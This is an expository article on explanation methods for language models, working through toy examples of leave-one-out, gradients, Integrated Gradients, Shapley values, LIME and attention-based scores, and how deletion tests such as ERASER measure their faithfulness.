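# Do explanation methods for language models work across tasks, and when are they good enough for decisions?

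## What it means to explain a language model's output

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Explanation methods try to show which parts of an input led to a particular output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on one output. Software can show these scores as a heat map over the text, with darker shading where the influence was greater. Some researchers instead infer influence from attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that set how much information from one word feeds into the model's representation at another position.

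Researchers developed most of these methods for text classifiers, systems that give a text a label such as "positive" or "spam". Classification was the usual task in language processing until about 2019, according to Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. Then researchers found that they could simply type a question into a large model, and the field turned to generating text. People now apply the same explanation methods to chatbot answers, summaries and search results, where the methods may not work as well and their scores may not even mean the same thing.

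### From tokens to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In English, most tokens are whole words. In other languages, they tend to be smaller. For example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens, three of them for "Energieinhalt". Attribution methods score tokens, so one German noun can get three scores, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

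Each token then becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. The embeddings pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. After the last layer, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. In the textbook's example, after the words "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the most likely next word is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

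Attention does its work inside the layers, and it is the only step at which information moves from one token's position to another's. In an earlier draft of the same textbook Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call it "really just a weighted sum", with complications. For every token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of each token *j* that it may draw on, which gives a score for how well the two match:

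score(*i*, *j*) = (query of *i* · key of *j*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors, and the division keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the result for position *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

In a toy example, a classifier with a single attention step processes the review "not very good" and updates the vector at the position of "good". The scores and value vectors below are invented, and the rest is calculated from them.

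| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 2 | 0.665 | (−2, 1) | (−1.33, 0.67) |
| very | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) |
| good | 1 | 0.245 | (3, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| Sum | | 1 | | (−0.60, 0.76) |

Suppose also that the classifier uses the first number of the sum, −0.60, as its logit for "positive" and the opposite, 0.60, as its logit for "negative". Softmax then gives "negative" a probability of 0.77.

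Three reasonable ways to measure the influence of the word "very" disagree, even on a three-word input with a single attention step. Its attention weight is 0.09. Its own contribution to the number that decides the label is zero, because its value vector has a zero in the corresponding position. Deleting the word increases the other two attention weights to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises the probability of "negative" by two percentage points, to 0.79, so by this measure "very" made that label slightly less likely.

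In a real model, each layer has several attention "heads" working in parallel, each with its own weights. The original transformer, on which current language models build, had eight heads per layer. A model with 12 such layers has 96 attention weights for a single pair of positions, and there is no rule for which one counts as *the* weight. The layers also mix information across positions, so after the first layer, the vector at the position of "good" already contains some information from "not" and "very". A high weight on that position in a later layer is therefore not simply a high weight on the word "good".

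### Labels, texts and rankings

For the purposes of explanation, what matters most about a task is the form of its output.

The simplest output is one label. The input may be a single text, such as a film review, or two texts that the model has to relate, as in sentence-pair tasks. Two common sentence-pair tasks are natural language inference, where the model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and fact-checking, where it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), part of the task is to match "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other. One score per token cannot express that match, because it is a relation between two phrases. The number to explain is still clear, though, because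 there is only one label and the model gives it one probability.

With generated text there is no such single number. An answer of 40 tokens comes from 40 successive predictions, each with its own set of probabilities, and the probability of the whole answer is their product:

p(answer | prompt) = p(*y*₁ | prompt) × p(*y*₂ | prompt, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*₄₀ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*₃₉)

The formula also shows that every token the model generates becomes part of its input at the next step, whereas a classifier's label is only an output.

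Search engines and other retrieval systems rank documents. Typically a model gives each document a relevance score, and the system sorts by score. Suppose document A gets 7.1 and document B gets 6.9. One can explain A's score much as one would explain a classifier's logit, but A's rank above B depends on the difference between their scores. A query word that raises both scores by the same amount helps explain why each document scored high, but not their order.

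### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose that a method has produced a heat map. What would make it a good one? Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often run together. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, or, put less grandly, what actually drove the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. (The vocabulary is not settled. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found different papers using one term for different properties and different terms for one property; "fidelity" is a common synonym for faithfulness.)

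An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a second component, trained on reasons that people wrote, writes a reason for each of the model's decisions. Suppose the model classifies film reviews, and has learned to label reviews negative when they name a certain director because such reviews happened to be nearly always negative in its training data. The second component has learned how people justify a bad review, so it writes that the critic found the plot slow. If the review does complain about the plot, readers will probably accept this reason, even though the classifier based the label on the director's name. Nothing in the second component's training makes its reasons match how the classifier reached its decision.

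An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a deliberately extreme case in which a heat map marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users find the first kind more convincing, trust the model more when they see it, and so do better at their task, even though the individual scores are meaningless. Sun treats this practical help as a third quality, utility, which needs its own measurement. Utility may be enough for some purposes, but it is not enough for a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting.

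They ask for ways to establish that a method is faithful enough to be useful, rather than perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model, so it leaves things out and will diverge from what the model did on some inputs. Every method would therefore eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They also suggest that whether a method is faithful enough may depend on the task. The same method might be faithful for sentiment in film reviews but unfaithful for some kind of question answering. In 2020 this was a conjecture and a call for research.

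### Three questions about transfer

Asking whether a method transfers from one task to another mixes up at least three questions.

Whether an explanation method can be computed for a task depends on access to the model and on having a number to explain. Some methods need the model's internals, such as its attention weights or its gradients (measures of how the output responds to tiny changes in the input). Outsiders can get these from open-weight models, whose makers publish all the trained numbers, but not from closed models, which they can reach only through an app or a programming interface. Methods that delete words and run the model again need less access but many runs. If the output is a paragraph or a ranked list, someone also has to choose which number to explain. For open models, these are mostly solved engineering problems. Sun, for example, lists several recent adaptations of the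 standard methods to models that generate many tokens. However, being able to compute the scores does not show that they are right.

Only testing can show whether the scores stay faithful on a new task, and a good result on film reviews does not guarantee one elsewhere. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test measures faithfulness indirectly and relies on its own assumptions. Sun notes that conclusions can therefore vary between tasks and models.

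When an attribution method built for classifiers is applied to a generative model, its scores may no longer answer the same question. This is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is which tokens helped to predict "noir", and every available token can receive a score, the method points to "Le chien est", the words the model has just produced. That is correct, since those words make an adjective likely. If the question is which English word accounts for "noir", and only tokens in the prompt can receive a score, the same method points to "black". For a classifier, the two questions are the same because the model has produced no earlier words that could receive part of the score.

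A method can pass a faithfulness test and still be a poor guide to where a model's answer came from. Sun examined highlights, the words that a method marks as most important, in cases where a model could answer either from a supplied document or from what it had learned in training. Highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether the model had used the document, which is what someone checking a chatbot's sources wants to know.

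### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Different tasks require different things from an explanation, and word scores provide only some of them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a loan officer who makes the final decision on an application after seeing a model's recommendation. The officer wants to know why the model recommends approval or denial, and how earlier applicants with similar profiles repaid their loans. A heat map of word scores doesn't contain those repayment histories. The applicant needs a short list of things to change, and Subhash and colleagues point out that every item on it has to work.

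Lending also shows how easily people can mistake an explanation's plausibility for its overall quality. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) presents a language model that decides on mortgage applications and writes explanations for different audiences. Expert underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model on criteria including clarity and trust. These ratings measure how the explanations strike people, which is useful for judging how well they communicate, but an underwriter who wants to know whether the model really gave weight to an applicant's debts would need different evidence.

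For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers on five continents. The fact-checkers wanted an automated tool to point to the specific evidence behind its verdict, down to the video frame, and to lay out its steps so that a reader could repeat them. Confidence scores on their own did not help much; one participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" They wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for instance that a key report came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. Attribution might point to the evidence, but it does not provide a repeatable search or a judgement about a source.

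An auditor examines thousands of a system's decisions and is less concerned with whether any one explanation satisfies the person who receives it. Subhash and colleagues write that regulators see interpretable models as a way to audit algorithms for safety and fairness. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI), in *Managing explanations* (2025), lists the limited explainability of complex models, particularly in critical business uses, among the significant challenges for banks and their regulators. In an audit, faithfulness matters more than polish, and explanations must be equally faithful across groups. If a method's explanations are accurate for one group of applicants and poor for another, an auditor who relies on them could miss discrimination against the second group.

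## How attribution and attention methods score words

Suppose that a sentiment classifier reads the two-word review "not good". Let *n* be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, let *g* do the same for "good", and let the classifier's score be

*f*(*n*, *g*) = 2*g* − 3*ng*

where a positive score means a favourable review. "Good" on its own scores 2. "Not" on its own scores 0, as does an empty text, and the two words together score −1. Nobody needs an explanation method for a model this simple, which makes it a good place to see what the methods measure. Even here, standard methods disagree about whether "good" raised the score or lowered it.

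### Leaving words out

The most direct method is to remove a word, run the model again and see how much the score changes:

score of word *i* = *f*(whole text) − *f*(text without word *i*)

Suppose a model gives "not good" a score of −1. Removing "good" leaves "not", which scores 0, so "good" gets −1 − 0 = −1. Removing "not" leaves "good", which scores 2, so "not" gets −1 − 2 = −3. Researchers call this method leave-one-out, occlusion or blank-out. It works on any model that returns a score, even without access to its internals, and takes one extra run per word.

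One can remove a word by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder token. Both leave an odd text, and the oddness may cause part of the change in the score.

The typical failure occurs when words are redundant. Suppose a model scores any review 1 if it contains "great" or "loved", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone leaves the score at 1, so both words get an attribution of zero and the heat map is blank, even though they produced the entire score.

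### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. The method uses gradients for the words' embeddings, because words themselves can't change slightly. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (the same calculation that developers use in training) give the gradients for every token. Gradients are therefore among the methods that need the least compute, but they require access to the model's internals.

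To apply this to "not good", let *n* and *g* take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for "good" is 2 − 3*n* and the gradient for "not" is −3*g*. In the actual review both values are 1, so the gradients are −1 and −3. A common variant, input × gradient, multiplies each gradient by the input value, which changes nothing here because both values are 1. The results match leave-one-out, but only because this *f* is linear in each word when the other is fixed. Neural networks are nonlinear, so in a real model the two methods can differ a lot.

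The best-known failure of gradients is saturation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out. Increasing *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, so the feature has a large effect, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient method assigns the feature little importance. In deep networks, gradients can also be noisy, varying sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients over many slightly perturbed copies of the input, which requires more passes through the model.

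For a real model, the software also has to combine many numbers into one score. A gradient method returns one number for every dimension of a token's embedding, so a word made of two tokens has two long lists of numbers. *Inseq*, a toolkit by Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) for applying these methods to text generators, can merge such lists into one score. Adding the numbers preserves the sign. Another common choice is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, which is never negative. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, by Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), uses the norm for its plain gradient scores. A heat map made from norms can show that "good" mattered, but not in which direction.

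### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The user first picks a baseline input that stands for the absence of information. For text, they recommend replacing every token's embedding with a vector of zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the real input *x*, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

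IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

For "not good" with a zero baseline, *n* and *g* rise together from 0 to 1, so both equal *α* at every point on the line:

- "good": ∫₀¹ (2 − 3*α*) d*α* = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5
- "not": ∫₀¹ −3*α* d*α* = −1.5

The two scores add up to −1, which is the difference between the model's output on "not good" (−1) and on the baseline (0). This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for any smooth enough model. Integrated Gradients also works on the saturated example above, where the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 0.993, so the feature gets credit for the whole rise.

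Completeness gives the scores a unit. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. A score of −1.5 means that the method assigns a drop of 1.5 points to that word. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially useful when people use the model's output as a number, as in setting an insurance premium, rather than just to pick a label.

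Computers approximate the integral by adding up gradients at a series of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so strongly curved. Madsen and colleagues used 50, which took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used only 16 on much larger models to save memory. Users can check whether they have taken enough steps by testing for completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference in outputs.

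The method's weak point is the baseline and the path from it to the real text. A vector of zeros is not the embedding of any word, and neither are the points along the path, so the method averages gradients at points where training never constrained the model. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of unimportance.

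DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are related methods that take less computation. They use special rules to pass the output score backwards through the network and need only one backward pass. However, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that both can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among players who had contributed to it together. To explain a classifier, treat the words as the players and the model's score as the payoff. Add the words to an empty text one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average over every possible order. "Not good" has only two orders:

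| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −1 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| Average | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The general formula for a text of *d* words is

*φᵢ* = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of words that leaves out word *i*. The last bracket is the change from adding word *i* to that set, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before it.

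Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP, now a standard tool. They proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties together. The first is completeness, which they call local accuracy. The second is that absent features get zero. The third, consistency, is that a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context.

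Exact Shapley values take too much computation for almost any real text. The number of word sets doubles with each added word, so 20 words require more than a million model runs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about that length. Software therefore estimates the scores from a random sample of orders or word sets.

Shapley scores also require a rule for what the model's score is when some words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over all inputs that share the remaining words. This is hard to estimate, so software often assumes that words occur independently and fills the gaps from other texts. The difference matters whenever words go together. If a text keeps "Los" and loses "Angeles", the full definition usually fills the gap with "Angeles", because that word usually follows, and "Los" gets credit for both. Under independence, any word may fill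 the gap, and the model may score a phrase that nobody would write. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement over which version to prefer, and endorse the advice to name the version when publishing Shapley scores.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on "not good", but they can give different scores in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one along the entire line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

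### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a simpler model that people can read. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Leaving aside a limit on how many words may appear in the explanation, it chooses the intercept *a* and the word scores *bᵢ* that minimise

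Σ_z *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − (*a* + Σᵢ *bᵢzᵢ*)]²

where *z* is a copy, *zᵢ* is 1 if the copy contains word *i*, and *π*(*z*) is the weight for its similarity to the original.

"Not good" has four versions: the full review, each word alone, and the empty text. If the full review has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the best linear fit is 2 − 2.4*n* − 0.4*g*, which gives "good" a score of −0.4. Raising the weight of the empty text to 0.25 makes that score exactly zero, and any higher weight makes it positive. The user or the software chooses these weights, and nothing in the classifier determines what they should be.

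The fit is also imperfect. It predicts −0.8 for the full review instead of −1, because a linear model cannot represent one word reversing the meaning of another. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. To address the imperfect fit, Lundberg and Lee found a formula for the weights, *π*, that makes the fit exact for the full text and the empty one and makes the regression return Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives "good" +0.5 and "not" −1.5.

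LIME's random sampling adds another source of error, since two runs on the same text can draw different altered copies of it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this among the uncertainties that LIME users should not overlook.

Even rough scores can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right 94 per cent of the time on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

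### Why the methods disagree about "good"

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Input × gradient | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| LIME, with an empty-text weight of 0.1 | −2.4 | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Shapley values, starting from an empty text | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

Every number in this table is correct. The model's score is 2*g* − 3*ng*, where the 2*g* term belongs to "good" alone and the −3*ng* term exists only when both words are present. The methods differ in how they divide the shared term. Leave-one-out assigns the full −3 to each word, because removing either one eliminates it. "Good" therefore gets 2 − 3 = −1 and "not" gets −3, and these scores add up to −4 because the −3 is counted twice. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients split the −3 evenly, so "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 and "not" gets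 −1.5.

The sign for "good" depends on the comparison. Averaged over contexts with and without "not", "good" raises the score, so it gets +0.5. In this particular review it lowers the score, and deleting it to leave "not" alone would raise the score from −1 to 0. A single number per word can't show both effects, so a reader could wrongly take +0.5 to mean that deleting "good" would lower the score here. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this danger is general for methods like SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

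Completeness does not settle which scores are right, because many sets of scores add up to −1. The scores depend on how the words are added to the empty text. If "not" is added first, it gets 0 and "good" gets −1. If "good" is added first, it gets +2 and "not" gets −3. Shapley values average the scores from these two orders, while Integrated Gradients fades both words in together at the same rate, and both methods produce scores that add up to −1.

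Such disagreements are common on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and the same notion of a missing word. Otherwise it mostly reflects those choices. I think the example supports their argument, since the five rows above all describe one model whose workings are fully known.

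### Choosing a baseline

The scores also change if the method stays the same and only the baseline changes. For "not good", Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on every row of this table:

| Baseline | Output on baseline | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| "good" alone | 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| "not" alone | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both words half present | 0.25 | −1.125 | −0.125 | −1.25 |

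When the baseline is "good" alone, the scores explain why the review is worse than "good", and "not" gets the whole difference of −3. A word already in the baseline always gets zero, however much the model relies on it. The last row is roughly the result of averaging over texts in which each word appears half the time, and there the score for "good" is negative again. Sarpong and Commey report the same effect in real models, where a zero baseline and an average baseline can give opposite signs for most features of the same input.

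They do not consider this a defect, because different baselines give different comparisons. They fault researchers who do not state their baseline, or who present baseline-dependent scores as the only correct ones. An image model could at least receive a black picture as input, but text has no equally natural blank, so the choice of baseline needs more justification.

### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer a shortcut, because the model already computes them. Researchers have argued for years about whether they explain predictions at all, but one must first decide which weights to use, since every head in every layer has its own. Madsen and colleagues left attention out of their tests of a transformer because there is no one specific way to convert such a model's weights into word scores.

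Scoring words by attention requires choosing a layer, a position to read from and a way to combine the heads. Averaging the heads is common, but each head's output is then transformed by its own trained numbers, so equal attention weights in two heads can have very different effects. Each layer also adds its input back to its output through a residual connection, so some information bypasses attention. After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each position separately, and this network holds most of the layer's trained numbers.

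Attention weights are especially hard to interpret in higher layers because information mixes between positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". The average rank correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.10 in the next three and only 0.29 in the last.

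Their remedy, attention rollout, traces information back to the input words. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the resulting table of weights *A* half and half with a table *I* in which every token attends only to itself, to allow for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

rollout = (0.5*A*_L + 0.5*I*) × … × (0.5*A*₁ + 0.5*I*)

In a two-layer model that reads "not good" from left to right, "not" can attend only to itself. If "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second, rollout halves these to 0.3 and 0.1, so "good" keeps a weight of 0.9 on itself in the second layer. Information from "not" can reach "good" in the second layer (0.1), or reach it in the first layer and stay there (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27). Rollout adds these to give "not" a score of 0.37, nearly twice its raw weight in the last layer.

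In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, reached 0.70, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. These figures measure agreement with another attribution method, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of faithfulness. The gain did not appear in a sentiment classifier, where raw attention, rollout and flow all had correlations of about 0.1 with gradients.

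Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer, and it ignores the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as describing rollout's approximation, not how the model's internal representations evolve. Rollout also does not use the model's output, so, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, it produces the same map whichever label the model favours. Its scores are never negative, so they cannot show that one word supports a label and another counts against it. Abnar and Zuidema add that in models that generate text, rollout is biased toward the earliest tokens unless the user corrects for this, because every later position can attend to them.

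### Adding value vectors and gradients

An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector enters the sum, but not what the vector contains. A token with a high weight can therefore contribute little if its value vector is very short. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) describes earlier findings that models can give high weights to such tokens, particularly frequent and uninformative words.

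Value zeroing takes this into account. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and recompute the layer's output at the position of interest. They measure the change in that output by cosine distance, which is 0 if two vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. They leave the token's query and key unchanged because removing the token entirely would also change all the other attention weights, and the result would reflect a different attention pattern from the one under study.

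The earlier example of the review "not very good" and the toy classifier with a single attention step shows the difference. At the position of "good", the attention weights were 0.67 for "not", 0.09 for "very" and 0.24 for "good", and the value vectors were (−2, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0). Zeroing the value vectors one at a time gives distances of 1.52 for "not", 0.002 for "very" and 0.07 for "good". "Not" therefore dominates far more by this measure than by attention weight.

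Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one known word determines the correct grammatical form of another. In BERT, raw attention identified the decisive word less well than random scores did, while value zeroing did better than the other layer-by-layer methods they compared. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied value zeroing to text generators as well. But the method measures a word's effect on an internal representation, one layer at a time. It does not show whether that effect pushed the output up or down, and it has to repeat the calculation for every token.

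Gradients can supply the missing link to the output. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, starts from the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the output of an attention layer, which shows the directions in which a change would raise that logit. It then measures how far each token's contribution points that way:

score of token *i* in one layer = max(0, Σ_c *w_c* × *λᵢ* × *v_ic*)

Here *w_c* is the gradient for dimension *c*, *λᵢ* is the token's attention weight and *v_ic* is entry *c* of its value vector. Huang and Chan add up the scores over several layers. In practice they replace the attention weights with rescaled query–key scores, because softmax tends to concentrate nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

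With the ordinary attention weights, the method gives "not" in "not very good" a score of 1.33 for the label "negative" and gives the other two words zero. For the label "positive", "good" gets 0.73 and the others get zero. Unlike rollout, the method therefore distinguishes between labels. But because it sets negative values to zero, an explanation of "negative" does not show that "good" counted against that label, and the scores are no longer complete.

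### Access and cost

The table shows what it takes to explain one output number for a text of 300 tokens.

| Method | Needs the model's internals | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | Yes | 1 forward pass |
| Gradient, input × gradient, Grad-ELLM | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | Yes | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Value zeroing, all layers | Yes | equivalent of 300 forward passes |
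| Leave-one-out | No | 301 forward passes |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | No | 5,000 forward passes |
| Kernel SHAP | No | 1 forward pass per sampled word set |
| Exact Shapley values | No | 2³⁰⁰ forward passes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Most methods that work without access to a model's internals need a lot of computation. Ribeiro and colleagues could use LIME to explain a prediction of a small text classifier on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples. But for large language models, *AtMan* (2023) estimates that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand forward passes and calls them impractical.

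Even these methods need a numerical score for the model's output. If a closed system returns only a label, LIME can use 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes. But if removing a word lowers the model's confidence from 99 to 60 per cent without changing the label, the word appears to have no effect.

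## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers have no known correct explanations of a real model's predictions to compare against, so they test whether what an explanation implies is true. If a heat map correctly shows which words drove a prediction, removing those words should change the prediction more than removing other words would. Most tests of faithfulness build on this idea, and most disputes about them arise because removing words produces text unlike what the model was trained on.

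### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, proposed two measures that many later studies use. Both start from the label that the model gives the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | highlighted words alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the highlighted words were removed. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because a low score means the highlighted words alone preserved the prediction.

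Suppose a classifier gives "The movie is great. I really liked it." a 0.96 probability of being positive, and three heat maps highlight different words. The probability is invented.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great", "liked" | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| "movie", "really" | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
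| "great" | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Highlighting "great" and "liked" does well on both measures, and highlighting "movie" and "really" does badly on both. Highlighting only "great" does well on sufficiency, because one clear word of praise is enough for the label, but poorly on comprehensiveness, because "liked" remains when "great" is removed. Someone who looked only at comprehensiveness would conclude that "great" hardly mattered.

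Attribution methods give every word a score, so the tester also has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and averaging the results. A deletion curve plots the model's confidence on one text against the share of words removed, and it falls steeply at the start if the ranking is good. Some researchers plot the model's accuracy over a whole test set instead. Removing half the words of a text will usually hurt the model whichever words they are, so the standard comparison is a curve made by removing words in random order.

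On a fact-checking dataset, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.212 for LIME, 0.059 for gradients, 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores, so the words with the highest attention weights mattered barely more to the model's prediction than words chosen at random. The gap was narrower on film reviews, at 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention matched the passages that people had marked in those reviews better than LIME did, so its explanations were more plausible even though they were less faithful. On the two datasets with the longest documents, where the models performed poorly, no method reached 0.05.

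LIME may succeed because it works the same way as the test, by removing words and observing how the output changes. Whether this is an unfair advantage depends on whether removing words is a fair way to examine a model.

### The problem with blanked-out text

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main objection, using image classifiers. Machine learning assumes that a model's inputs will resemble its training data. A picture with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike that data, or "out-of-distribution", and the model may fail on it for that reason even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

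They measured this effect on a standard classifier that recognised 76.7 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New models trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, only about 13 points below the original accuracy. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived the damage, but the original model could not use it.

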